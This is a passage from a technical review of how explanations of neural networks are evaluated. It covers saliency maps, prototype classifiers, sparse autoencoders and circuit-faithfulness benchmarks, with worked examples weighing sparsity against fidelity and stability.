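| Method | MNIST sensitivity | MNIST infidelity | CIFAR-10 sensitivity | CIFAR-10 infidelity | ImageNet sensitivity | ImageNet infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
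| Integrated gradients | 0.47 → 0.26 | 1.88 → 1.72 | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.23 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 → 0.29 | 2.38 → 1.88 | 1.18 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.93 | 1.09 → 0.41 | 0.15 → 0.15 |

Smoothing made neither infidelity nor sensitivity worse. On ImageNet, it roughly halved sensitivity and left infidelity almost unchanged, so most of the benefit there was in stability. But fidelity and stability don't always go together. Yeh and colleagues also built maps that minimise infidelity directly. On ImageNet, these had by far the lowest infidelity, 0.04, but their sensitivity was 1.33, higher than any in the table.

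The benefit depends on the amount of noise, which the user has to choose. In *SAM* (2020), Bansal and colleagues found that the maps from many attribution methods can change radically when a method's settings change, and that their accuracy scores change too. Subhash and colleagues cite this work for the claim that averaging can drastically reduce faithfulness. SmoothGrad's low fidelity in the experiments by Kiourti and colleagues is consistent with that claim. These results are compatible with those of Yeh and colleagues, who claim an improvement only for modest smoothing.

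Lower infidelity also didn't make the smoothed maps much more useful to people. Yeh and colleagues trained two classifiers on pictures with an animal in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier relied on the animal and the other on the caption. Sixteen participants who tried to tell which half a classifier used were right 47% of the time with gradient maps and 50% with smoothed ones, no better than guessing. Maps that minimised infidelity for removing one half of the picture raised this to 88%, though designing maps this way nearly builds the answer into the explanation.

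### Guided backpropagation

A map can also look clean because the method has removed evidence. To compute a gradient, a program passes a signal backwards through the network, from the output to the pixels. Guided backpropagation does the same but discards negative signals at every unit along the way. Consider

$$f = \max(a, 0) - 3\max(b, 0)$$

with $a = b = 1$. The gradient is 1 for $a$ and −3 for $b$. Guided backpropagation gives 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, because the signal to $b$'s unit is negative. Its map has one entry instead of two, and the missing feature is the one with the larger effect. The map would be the same if the −3 were −30 or −0.1, although those are very different models.

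Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested for this kind of insensitivity by randomising a network's weights. Yeh and colleagues report that several heatmap methods produced the same maps afterwards. They ran a milder version of the test, randomising only the last layer. The gradient maps changed a lot, with a rank correlation of 0.17 between the maps before and after. But the correlation was 0.57 when they used absolute values, and 0.62 when they also applied smoothing. Someone looking at a map of absolute values might not notice that the last layer had been randomised.

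Guided backpropagation's measured infidelity is still no worse than the plain gradient's, and on ImageNet it is lower. But the plain gradient is a weak baseline, since the best map on ImageNet had about a sixth of the gradient's infidelity. The toy network proves that guided backpropagation can hide evidence against a class, but it doesn't show how often this matters in practice, and infidelity doesn't seem to detect it.

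### Cutting each map before averaging

The guarantee for averaged heatmaps in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* rests on a proof that a pixel with an averaged score of $z$, on a scale from 0 to 1, will still outscore every pixel whose averaged score is now at most

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(z) - 2\rho/\sigma\big)$$

after any change to the image of total size ρ. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. More noise gives a stronger guarantee.

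For SmoothGrad with absolute values averaged, the guarantee was useless on ImageNet, partly because the usual 50 noisy copies leave too much uncertainty in the averages. Two pixels' scores would have to differ by at least 0.79 for the higher one to be certain to stay higher. Using 8,192 copies reduces the allowance for error in each average from 0.395 to 0.031, but even that was not enough. The method scales each map so that its highest score is 1, which probably leaves most scores near zero and too close together to separate.

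The paper solves this by making every map sparse before averaging. In each noisy copy, the top 10% of pixels get a score of 1 and the rest get 0, so a pixel's average is the share of copies in which it reached the top 10%. If $2\rho/\sigma$ is 0.5, a pixel with an average of 0.9 is guaranteed to stay ranked above every pixel with an average below 0.7, after allowing for sampling error. A pixel with an average of 0.04 isn't guaranteed to stay above any other. Thresholding helps because it spreads the averages out, and this sparsified SmoothGrad has usable guarantees on ImageNet.

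Here, sparser maps are more stable under input changes, but the guarantee is modest. The reported certificates used ρ = 0.03, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image, that is about a fiftieth of one brightness step per value. The random noise that Ghorbani and colleagues used, 8 steps per value, was about 400 times larger. The guarantee also applies only to a longer list of top pixels. With very small changes and many copies, a pixel that reaches the top tenth in at least half of the copies is guaranteed a place only in the top fifth.

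The averaged map is not necessarily sparse either. If noise completely reshuffled the pixel ranking, every pixel would rank in the top tenth in about 10% of the copies, and the averaged map would be flat.

The paper also tested the maps on CIFAR-10 by attacking them with small changes designed to alter the ranking of pixels. A slightly relaxed form of the sparsified method was much more stable than SmoothGrad, but only as stable as a variant that averages squared gradients and has no threshold. Squaring also concentrates a map, so this result isn't evidence against concentration, but it does suggest that the threshold isn't essential. The paper's evidence for the quality of its maps is example pictures rather than a fidelity score.

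### Adversarial training

Adversarial training leaves the explanation method alone and changes the classifier. During training, it alters each image slightly in the way that most damages the prediction, and the classifier has to learn to cope. A classifier with a single layer is enough to see why this might produce sparser heatmaps. Let its score be $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let the adversary move every pixel by up to ε. The worst it can do is to reduce the margin of the correct answer to

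$$y\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} - \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \sum_i \big(y\,w_i x_i - \varepsilon |w_i|\big).$$

Each weight now has a penalty of $\varepsilon|w_i|$, which is nearly the same as the lasso's. If the average of $y\,x_i$ over the training images is smaller than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, the penalty exceeds pixel $i$'s average contribution, so training tends to shrink that pixel's weight towards zero.

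Integrated gradients, measured from a black image, gives pixel $i$, with weight $w_i$ and value $x_i$, a score of $w_i x_i$. A pixel with zero weight gets a score of zero, so the map is sparser when more weights are zero. If every pixel moves by up to $\varepsilon$, the scores change by at most $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$ in total. Adversarial training penalizes this quantity, which makes the map both sparser and more stable.

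Chalasani and colleagues proved a more general version in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018). For a certain class of loss functions, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with an added penalty for unstable integrated gradients. They concluded, with a further assumption about the data, that the resulting explanations are concise and stable. The argument for one layer doesn't automatically carry over to a deep network, where the gradient differs for every image.

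*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* reports much less encouraging results. It tested attacks on the heatmaps of two networks for handwritten digits, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially. On average, 57.3% of the pixels in the top quarter stayed there after the attack in the ordinary network, and 58.5% in the adversarially trained one. Training against attacks on the heatmap raised the figure above 80%, though without a guarantee of robustness.

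The two results may not conflict. The overlap test counts a quarter of a digit image's pixels, which is 196. If adversarial training concentrates the scores on, say, 80 pixels, the other 116 counted pixels have nearly tied scores close to zero. A sparser map can then look unstable because the test counts more pixels than the map uses. Nobody can tell from the overlap alone whether this happened.

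Other evidence also favours adversarial training. Yeh and colleagues report that it lowered both the sensitivity and the infidelity of gradient maps, and in the VeriX+ experiments, a network trained to resist malicious changes had shorter guaranteed explanations. But these comparisons are also between different classifiers, and fidelity scores do not show whether the retrained one makes more mistakes.

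### Comparing many methods at once

If concentration generally made heatmaps better or worse, the effect should show up in benchmarks that score many methods on several properties. Klein and colleagues' LATEC benchmark (*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, 2024) ranks attribution methods on faithfulness, robustness (mainly input stability) and complexity, using several measures for each. A method can rank near the top on some measures and near the bottom on others.

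*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) used the same three dimensions to compare explanations of agents that learn by trial and error. RISE was the most stable method in every setting, while LIME had the sparsest maps. LIME's advantage came from its use of binary masks, because the Gini index of a binary mask depends only on how much of the image it covers.

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) has the most detailed recent figures. It compares its own method with ten others on six ImageNet classifiers, using about a thousand images. The insertion test starts from a blurred image, restores the pixels in the order of their scores and measures how quickly the model's confidence returns. This is a form of sufficiency, averaged over every possible length of the list. The deletion test blurs the original image in the same order and is closer to comprehensiveness. The table shows six of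 the methods on one classifier, ResNet-18, from most to least sparse.

| Method | Gini index | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG² | 0.714 | 0.369 | 0.179 |
| FRInGe | 0.706 | 0.492 | 0.130 |
| BlurIG | 0.634 | 0.563 | 0.096 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.608 | 0.415 | 0.178 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.513 | 0.477 | 0.122 |
| AGI | 0.504 | 0.347 | 0.212 |

There is no clear pattern, and the other classifiers don't supply one. Across all eleven methods, the rank correlation between the Gini index and the insertion score lies between 0.03 and 0.27 on the six networks. For deletion, with the sign reversed so that a positive value means sparser maps do better, it lies between −0.15 and 0.25. With eleven methods, correlations this small are indistinguishable from zero. (BlurIG's lead in both tests may owe something to the fact that it and the tests both work by blurring.)

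Insertion and deletion depend only on the order of the pixels. Squaring Ann's four loan scores raises their Gini index from 0.25 to 0.42 without changing their order. Squaring the pixel scores in a heatmap can likewise make it look more focused without affecting its score on either test.

Changing a single method gives a cleaner comparison. FRInGe has two terms that keep its calculations spatially smooth. When Martino and Tschiatschek removed both, the maps became sparser and did worse on insertion on all six networks. On ResNet-18, the Gini index rose from 0.71 to 0.79 and insertion fell from 0.49 to 0.35. When they removed only one of the terms, the maps became less sparse and insertion again got worse, so sparseness evidently did not determine the result.

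The input stability comparison covered only FRInGe and integrated gradients, on 64 images per network. FRInGe's heatmaps were sparser on every network, but its median sensitivity was lower on two networks and higher on four. On Inception-v3, its sensitivity was nearly three times as high as that of integrated gradients.

Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, found a similar separation among four methods that highlight regions instead of single pixels. Eigen-CAM consistently had the sparsest maps but the lowest average score on a test that masks the highlighted regions and measures how far the model's confidence falls (0.582, against 0.600 to 0.614 for the others). The gap is small, and Eigen-CAM had the best score for one network on CIFAR-10.

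However, an obvious weakness of Eigen-CAM is that it bases its heatmap on the strongest pattern in the network's internal activity and never uses the score of the predicted class. In a picture of a dog and a cat, it would highlight the same region to explain both "dog" and "cat".

### Models that explain themselves with prototypes

Part-prototype models build the explanation into the classifier. A neural network learns a set of typical image parts, called prototypes, such as the red beak of a particular bird, and compares them with patches of a new image. A simple final step, usually a weighted sum or a decision tree, turns the matches into a class. The explanation is the prototypes that the model found in the image, shown as small pictures.

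Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, reviewed the twelve properties of a good explanation for these models. Correctness of the reasoning and completeness with respect to the output hold by design, because the explanation is the model's final step. Explanation size is the number of prototypes, either in the whole model or in one prediction.

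ProtoPNet, an early model of this kind, learns separate prototypes for every class. It uses ten for each of 200 bird species, or 2,000 in total. ProtoTree and ProtoPool let classes share prototypes and need roughly a tenth as many. Over 200 of ProtoPNet's prototypes are identical or look alike, so some are unnecessary.

Removing exact copies costs nothing. If two prototypes always have the same similarity $s$ to an image, and the final step gives them weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, their joint contribution is

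$$w_1 s + w_2 s = (w_1 + w_2)\,s .$$

Replacing identical prototypes with one that has their combined weight leaves every prediction unchanged. Merging prototypes that only look alike can change some predictions, because their similarities to the same image may differ.

ProtoTree, the smaller model, also seems to be more stable. Nauta and Seifert describe a test by Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, who cropped or rotated images and checked whether the models still found the same prototypes. ProtoTree kept the same prototypes and the same path through its tree, while ProtoPNet found different prototypes, some from other classes.

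ProtoTree's smaller size may not be the reason, because the two models differ in many other ways. ProtoTree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, so a slightly lower similarity matters only if it changes the result of a test. ProtoPNet adds up similarities, and a list of its strongest matches can change whenever two of them are nearly tied. Its many look-alike prototypes make such ties more likely, though a swap between two of them would hardly matter to a reader. The models also differ in how they learn their prototypes and whether classes share them.

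Isolating the effect of the number of prototypes would require training the same architecture with, say, 200, 500 and 2,000 prototypes, several times each, and testing every model on the same crops and rotations. The repeated runs would also measure stability across reruns, about which there is little evidence. The ProtoPool paper reports negligible differences between runs, but only in how widely classes shared prototypes, so the prototypes themselves may have differed.

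Having fewer prototypes can also make each one harder to understand. Participants in a small study correctly guessed the class from a set of ProtoPNet's prototypes 98% of the time, and from ProtoTree's 55% of the time. Nauta and Seifert say this is expected because ProtoTree's prototypes don't belong to a single class. Those near the top of the tree, which many classes share, are especially hard to interpret.

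### Sun or dog

Nauta and Seifert give an extreme example of a prototype that is too general. A classifier that has to detect whether an image contains a sun or a dog could in theory learn a single prototype that responds to both. That is as compact as possible, but a reader would understand separate prototypes for the sun and the dog much more easily.

The example also helps compare the ways a shorter explanation can be worse. Suppose half of all images contain a sun and, independently, half contain a dog.

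| Version | Prototypes shown | Accuracy | Agreement between explanation and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses sun and dog, and shows both | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Model uses sun and dog, but shows only the sun | 1 | 100% | 75% |
| Model uses only the sun | 1 | 75% | 100% |
| Model uses one prototype for both | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Hiding the dog prototype is like cutting down an attribution. The model still works, but the explanation is wrong about images with a dog and no sun, which are a quarter of the total. If we remove the prototype from the model instead, the explanation is perfectly faithful, but the model misclassifies that same quarter. With the combined prototype, fidelity and accuracy both stay at 100%, but the prototype is harder for the reader to interpret, which neither figure measures.

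One therefore can't tell from a fidelity score whether a prototype model is too small. One has to check its accuracy, ideally against that of a larger version of the same model. A model with too few prototypes loses accuracy, much as Bassan and colleagues' self-explaining networks did on ImageNet.

In experiments that Nauta and Seifert cite, Hoffmann and colleagues found that image compression and imperceptible noise drastically lowered the similarity between ProtoPNet's prototypes and the images. Adversarial training and more varied training images made the prototypes more stable but reduced the model's accuracy.

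PIP-Net, a newer design by Nauta and others, is trained to avoid vague and unstable prototypes. It learns to give two altered versions of an image the same prototype scores, and its training also rewards differences between prototypes. On a collection of bird photographs, up to 93% of the patches most similar to a prototype showed the same part of the bird. PIP-Net displays several patches for each prototype, which should help with cases like the sun and the dog, where a single patch showing a sun would not reveal that the prototype also responds to dogs.

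Even when the reasoning is correct by design, an explanation can lose fidelity if the picture representing a prototype doesn't show exactly what the model responds to. One test is to delete the matching part of the image and see whether the similarity falls, but Nauta and Seifert warn that a part may occur more than once. If the test masks only one of four tyres, a tyre prototype will still match the others, so the test has to mask them all.

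Shortening the list for display also brings the original problem back. In a user study that Nauta and Seifert describe, Kim and colleagues showed participants only the last two prototypes on each path through ProtoTree, to reduce participants' mental effort. ProtoTree's decision depends on the whole path, and the last two steps don't show how the image reached them. When ProtoTree was right, participants could predict its answer from the explanation only 43% of the time.

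## Sparse features and small circuits inside neural networks

Unlike prototype models, most networks don't have built-in explanations, so researchers have to study their internal activity to explain them. When a language model reads a token (a word or a piece of one), each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. In GPT-2 small, an early language model that researchers still use as a test case, the list has 768 numbers. Individual numbers usually respond to many unrelated things, so reading them one by one explains little.

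Researchers try to simplify a neural network's internal activity in two ways. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation as a few features from a large learned dictionary. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that supposedly carries out a given task.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

SAEs rest on the assumption that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is the sum of the concepts present. At the token "Canada", these might be "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". An SAE tries to recover those directions in three steps:

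1. An encoder gives every feature in the dictionary a score for the activation $x$.
2. Most of the scores become zero. A ReLU SAE removes negative scores, a TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest, and a JumpReLU SAE keeps those above a learned threshold.
3. A decoder multiplies each remaining score by its feature's direction and adds the results, which gives a reconstruction $\hat x$.

For a ReLU SAE,

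$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat x = W_D h + b_D ,$$

and training minimises

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |h_i| .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the lasso penalty. The average number of nonzero scores per token, called L0, is the usual measure of an SAE's compactness.

Reconstruction error is one measure of fidelity. Another is how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation:

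$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0} .$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ is its loss with the activation set to zero. The score measures a form of sufficiency, and its baseline is generous. If the three losses are 2.5, 2.65 and 10, the score is 98%, although the 0.15 rise in loss means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by about 14%.

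### Fidelity and the number of active features

For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on two small language models, with an L0 between 20 and 1,000. Loss recovered rises with L0. Below 100 active features, the types differ clearly: BatchTopK (a TopK variant that applies the limit across a batch of tokens) does best and ReLU does worst. Between 100 and 500, most types do about equally well. The choice of SAE type therefore affects fidelity most when the explanation is short.

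Other measures respond differently to L0:

| Measure | L0 that tends to favour it |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Higher |
| General features fire whenever they apply | Higher |
| Changing one fact about a city or person without changing others | Above 400 |
| Detecting a labelled concept from a few features | Moderate |
| Features that people can understand | Often lower |

Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise. They also warn that results on labelled concepts differed substantially between the two models, so the recommendation may not apply to larger models.

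The second row concerns feature absorption. A feature for "starts with S" may fire on 95% of the tokens that start with S and fail on the rest, because more specific features already cover them. Leaving out the general feature means one fewer active feature on each of those tokens and doesn't harm the reconstruction, so the explanation is just as sufficient. But it is less correct, because a reader who sees that "starts with S" is inactive would wrongly conclude that the token doesn't start with S.

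### Why too low a limit produces wrong features

A tight limit on L0 can also change what the features mean. Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions of length 1. A fifth of inputs contain only A, a fifth contain only B, a fifth contain both and the rest contain neither. The dictionary has two entries, and the explanation may use only one per input. If the entries are A and B, the only errors are on inputs with both features, where the explanation misses one of them, so the average squared error is 0.2.

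Now turn the first entry from A towards B by an angle θ. With the best choice of entry and score for every input, the average error becomes

$$0.2\sin^2\theta + 0.2\,(1 - \sin 2\theta) .$$

The first term comes from inputs with only A, which the entry now fits slightly worse, and the second comes from inputs with both, which it fits better. For small angles, the harm grows with the square of θ and the benefit in proportion to θ, so a little mixing always reduces the error. The best angle is about 32°, with an error of 0.076. The entry is then roughly 0.85A + 0.53B, so even an input with only A gets an explanation that is partly B.

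In LIME, leaving out features changes only the coefficients of the listed ones. In an SAE, the features themselves become mixtures.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, used synthetic data with known features to show that an SAE can mix correlated features when its L0 is too low. Their smallest example had five features, each present in 40% of inputs, so an average of two were active at once (a true L0 of 2). One feature tended to appear together with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. When an SAE with an L0 of 1.8 was trained starting from the correct dictionary, its versions of the other four features all came to include some of the first. If the first feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, they all came to include a negative amount of it. In a language model, a learned feature for French poetry could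 similarly include a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature.

In a larger example with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared two dictionaries at an L0 of 5. The correct dictionary had a squared error of 4.88, and the trained one, which mixed features, had 2.73. They prove that if L0 is below its true value, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected error. Researchers who compare SAEs in the usual way, by plotting reconstruction error against L0, would therefore reject a correct SAE in favour of an incorrect one.

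A limit that was too high also caused mixing, but less than one that was too low. At an L0 of 18, many features were still correct, while at 5 all were affected. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training led to the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many features wrong.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average similarity between the directions in the dictionary. In their synthetic data, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, two small open models, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 were also best at detecting labelled concepts. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and 200 is outside the range Karvonen and colleagues recommend.

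The synthetic result is convincing, but the figure of 200 is much less certain. Some of the similarity curves are nearly flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trust the measure more for ruling out a low L0 than for finding the best one. Karvonen and colleagues found that concept detection was noisy and differed little between SAEs. The right L0 may also differ between features, in which case no single limit would suit all of them.

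*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that explain networks from the inside, gives another reason to doubt that public SAEs find the right features. The researchers tried to locate the part of an activation that holds the answer to a multiple-choice science question. They copied the chosen part from one question to another and checked whether the model's answer changed as predicted. On Gemma-2 2B, averaged over layers, the answer changed as predicted 82% of the time with selected numbers from the raw activation and 70% with selected SAE features. The result doesn't show whether a low L0 caused the SAE features' lower score.

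### The same data, a different dictionary

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested rerun stability by training SAEs on identical data in the same order, with only the random seed changed. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to make the total similarity as high as possible. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner by its encoder and decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

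Two training runs of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on Pythia 160M, with a dictionary of about 32,000 features, shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, they shared 30%. Among nine of the Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in another run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Some features therefore recur reliably, while others are nearly unique to one run.

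Unique features can still be interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Given that description, a language model could tell where the feature fired with a score of 0.865 out of 1, even though the closest feature in the other SAE was almost unrelated. Features shared by more runs tended to have better descriptions, though. An SAE seems to give one usable list of features rather than the complete list, which is also how Paulo and Belrose interpret their results.

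Overlap between seeds was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. It also fell when more features could be active per token, so by this measure the more compact explanations were more stable. That doesn't make them more correct, because mixing reduces the reconstruction error, and two SAEs with the same tight limit on active features could well learn similar mixtures.

ReLU SAEs with the lasso penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same L0. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that over 90% of features were shared, but those studies used ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries.

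In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tried to make the dictionary itself more stable. They grouped the activations into 32,000 clusters and required every feature's direction to be a weighted average of the cluster centres, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Without this restriction, a feature can point in a direction where there is no data. A relaxed version allows a small deviation from the average.

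They compared methods on DINOv2, an image model, running each method four times. Stability here is the average cosine similarity between matched features from two runs. $R^2$ is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains.

| Method | Stability | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.539 | 89.9% |
| ReLU SAE | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| Convex matrix factorisation (older method) | 0.933 | 55.5% |
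| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% |

The relaxed archetypal SAE explains only 0.2 points less variance than the TopK SAE, so its stability came with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. The ReLU SAE and the older method lost much more reconstruction quality in exchange for their stability.

Some of the stability may come from a shared starting point. In the pseudocode that Fel and colleagues give, each feature starts at one of the cluster centres, in a fixed order. If the four runs used the same list of centres, they all began with the same dictionary. Fixing the random seed has a similar effect. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the SAEs in one public collection used the same seed, which probably explains why another team could match their features across layers. A harder test would be to compute new cluster centres for every run.

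Fel and colleagues do have separate evidence that the archetypal features are better. They made collages of four objects from a known set and checked whether any single feature could detect each object. On DINOv2, accuracy was 94% for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 81% for the TopK SAE. Each set had between 9 and 20 objects, so always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time. The archetypal features were far above that baseline, but the TopK features were not.

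### Few active features can still need a long description

An explanation that lists 32 active features is harder to specify if the dictionary is larger. Naming one entry in a dictionary of 16,384 takes 14 bits, because $2^{14} = 16{,}384$, so naming 32 takes 448. With a dictionary of 1,048,576 entries, each name takes 20 bits and the list takes 640. L0 is 32 in both cases. (A code that ignores the order of the list would save about 118 bits either way.)

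Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose judging SAEs by description length, the number of bits needed to communicate an activation to a given accuracy. If each score takes $B$ bits and the dictionary has $D$ entries, the length per token is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D) .$$

Sending an activation through a public GPT-2 sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes 1,405 bits, with 65 active features, a dictionary of 25,000 entries and 7 bits per score. Sending all 768 numbers of the activation at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

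At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one entry would ever be active and the reconstruction would be perfect, but the explanation would only identify which text it was. The formula gives about 2,006 bits for this. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. With either figure, this description is longer than that of the SAE with 65 active features, although the comparison slightly favours that SAE because its reconstruction isn't exact.

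L0 and description length can also disagree about when to split features. Suppose A and B are each present in 10% of inputs. An SAE could use one feature for each, or three features that never occur together: "only A", "only B" and "both". Splitting always lowers L0, because an input with both then activates one feature instead of two. Communicating whether a feature with frequency $p$ is present takes $-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits on average.

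| Inputs with both A and B | L0, two features | L0, three features | Bits, two features | Bits, three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (as expected by chance) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

The split is worthwhile when A and B nearly always occur together. When they are unrelated, it lowers L0 but lengthens the description and gives the reader one more feature to learn.

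Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with different dictionary sizes and L0 but the same reconstruction error. The SAEs with the lowest L0 had features that looked like whole digits from the training data, while those with a high L0 had features that were small fragments. An SAE in between gave the shortest description, and its features were pen strokes that several digits could share.

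This result is appealing, but it comes from a single simple dataset. The bit count also leaves out the work of learning the dictionary. That work is negligible per token when a program decodes millions of tokens, but a person who reads a few explanations still has to find out what each listed feature means.

### How much of a model a small circuit recovers

SAE features describe the activity at one point in a network, whereas a circuit describes how the network performs a task from input to output. Its parts are usually attention heads (components that move information between tokens), other blocks of neurons, and the connections between them. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it, which means replacing the activity there with something uninformative.

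A standard task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The right answer is "Mary". In MIB, the ablated components get the activity they would have had on a counterfactual input, a similar sentence in which, for example, a different name is correct. Let $m$ be the model's preference for the right answer over the counterfactual one. The circuit's faithfulness is

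$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty circuit})} .$$

If $m$ is 3 for the full model, −3 with everything ablated and 2.4 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 5.4/6, or 0.9. Like the sufficiency gap, faithfulness measures whether the listed parts reproduce the output. It can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that push the output away from the right answer.

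Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. They score each method by the area between its faithfulness curve and a perfect faithfulness of 1, so lower scores are better. Random circuits score about 0.7. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each connection, scores 0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B on the task with names and 0.18 on hard science questions.

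These areas also put limits on the curves. The area is a weighted sum of the gaps at the ten sizes, so no single gap can be larger than the area divided by its weight. Allowing for rounding, circuits from edge attribution patching can be no further from perfect faithfulness than this:

| Connections kept | GPT-2, names (area 0.03) | Llama 3.1 8B, names (area 0.01) | Llama 3.1 8B, science (area 0.18) |
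|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.88 | 0.38 | No useful limit |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.20 | No useful limit |
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.46 |

A fifth of Llama's connections is therefore enough to recover at least 92% of its preference for the right name. But in a network with 30,000 connections, a fifth is 6,000, which is too many for anyone to read. The area depends very little on how well circuits small enough to read perform, because the sizes up to 2% have a combined weight of only 0.034. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at those sizes and everything from 5% upwards would still get an excellent score of 0.03.

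Circuits made of whole components also did much worse than circuits made of connections. For comparable methods on GPT-2, the areas were 0.27 and 0.03 respectively, where lower is better. Including a component means including all its outgoing connections, so a circuit made of components reaches its size limit quickly.

A faithful circuit can still be the wrong one. To check correctness directly, Mueller and colleagues trained a model with a known circuit for the task with names. They measured how often a method scores a connection in the true circuit above one outside it. On GPT-2, ablating each connection and measuring the effect exactly, instead of estimating it from gradients, gave the best area of any method, 0.02. On the model with the known circuit, the same method ranked true connections higher only 28% of the time, worse than random guessing. The researchers suggest this may be because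 the method is slow and was run on fewer examples. It also tests connections one at a time, like the deletion scores that missed both features of "a OR b".

### The method of ablation changes the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices that go into every faithfulness score, including what to ablate, what to replace it with and at which tokens. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination. The original circuit for the task with names is a set of connections, but the researchers who found it tested it by ablating whole components. Miller and colleagues conclude that scores are highly sensitive to these choices, and so depend on the test as well as the circuit.

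A simple example shows how the choice of replacement values alone can change the score. Suppose the preference for the right answer is the sum of 2.5 from the circuit, 0.5 from other components that respond to the names, and a constant 1 from components that don't. On the counterfactual input, the first two contributions become -2.5 and -0.5. The full model's preference is 4 on the original input and averages 1 over the two inputs. The components outside the circuit can be set to zero, to their average values, or to their values on the counterfactual input.

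| Replacement | Preference left | Share of the full model's 4 | MIB's faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.5 | 62.5% | 0.63 |
| Average | 3.5 | 87.5% | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual | 3.0 | 75% | 0.83 |

The circuit is the same in every row. Replacing parts with zero also removes the constant, which has nothing to do with the names. MIB's formula subtracts the empty circuit's result, which makes the last two rows agree. In a real network, where the parts' effects don't simply add together, this subtraction won't generally be enough.

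MIB's results show that the choice of replacement values also matters when searching for a circuit. For GPT-2, the area was 0.03 when edge attribution patching used counterfactual values and 0.29 when it used averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the final test also used counterfactual values. On the model with the known circuit, averages did slightly better, at 0.78 against 0.73. The large faithfulness advantage of counterfactual values therefore probably comes from matching the search to the test rather than from finding more of the right connections.

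### Circuits from different samples

A circuit also depends on the sample of inputs used to find it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats circuit discovery as a statistical estimate. A method scores each component on a sample of inputs, averages the scores, and applies a cut-off. Another sample gives different averages and possibly a different circuit. According to the paper, researchers seldom report this uncertainty.

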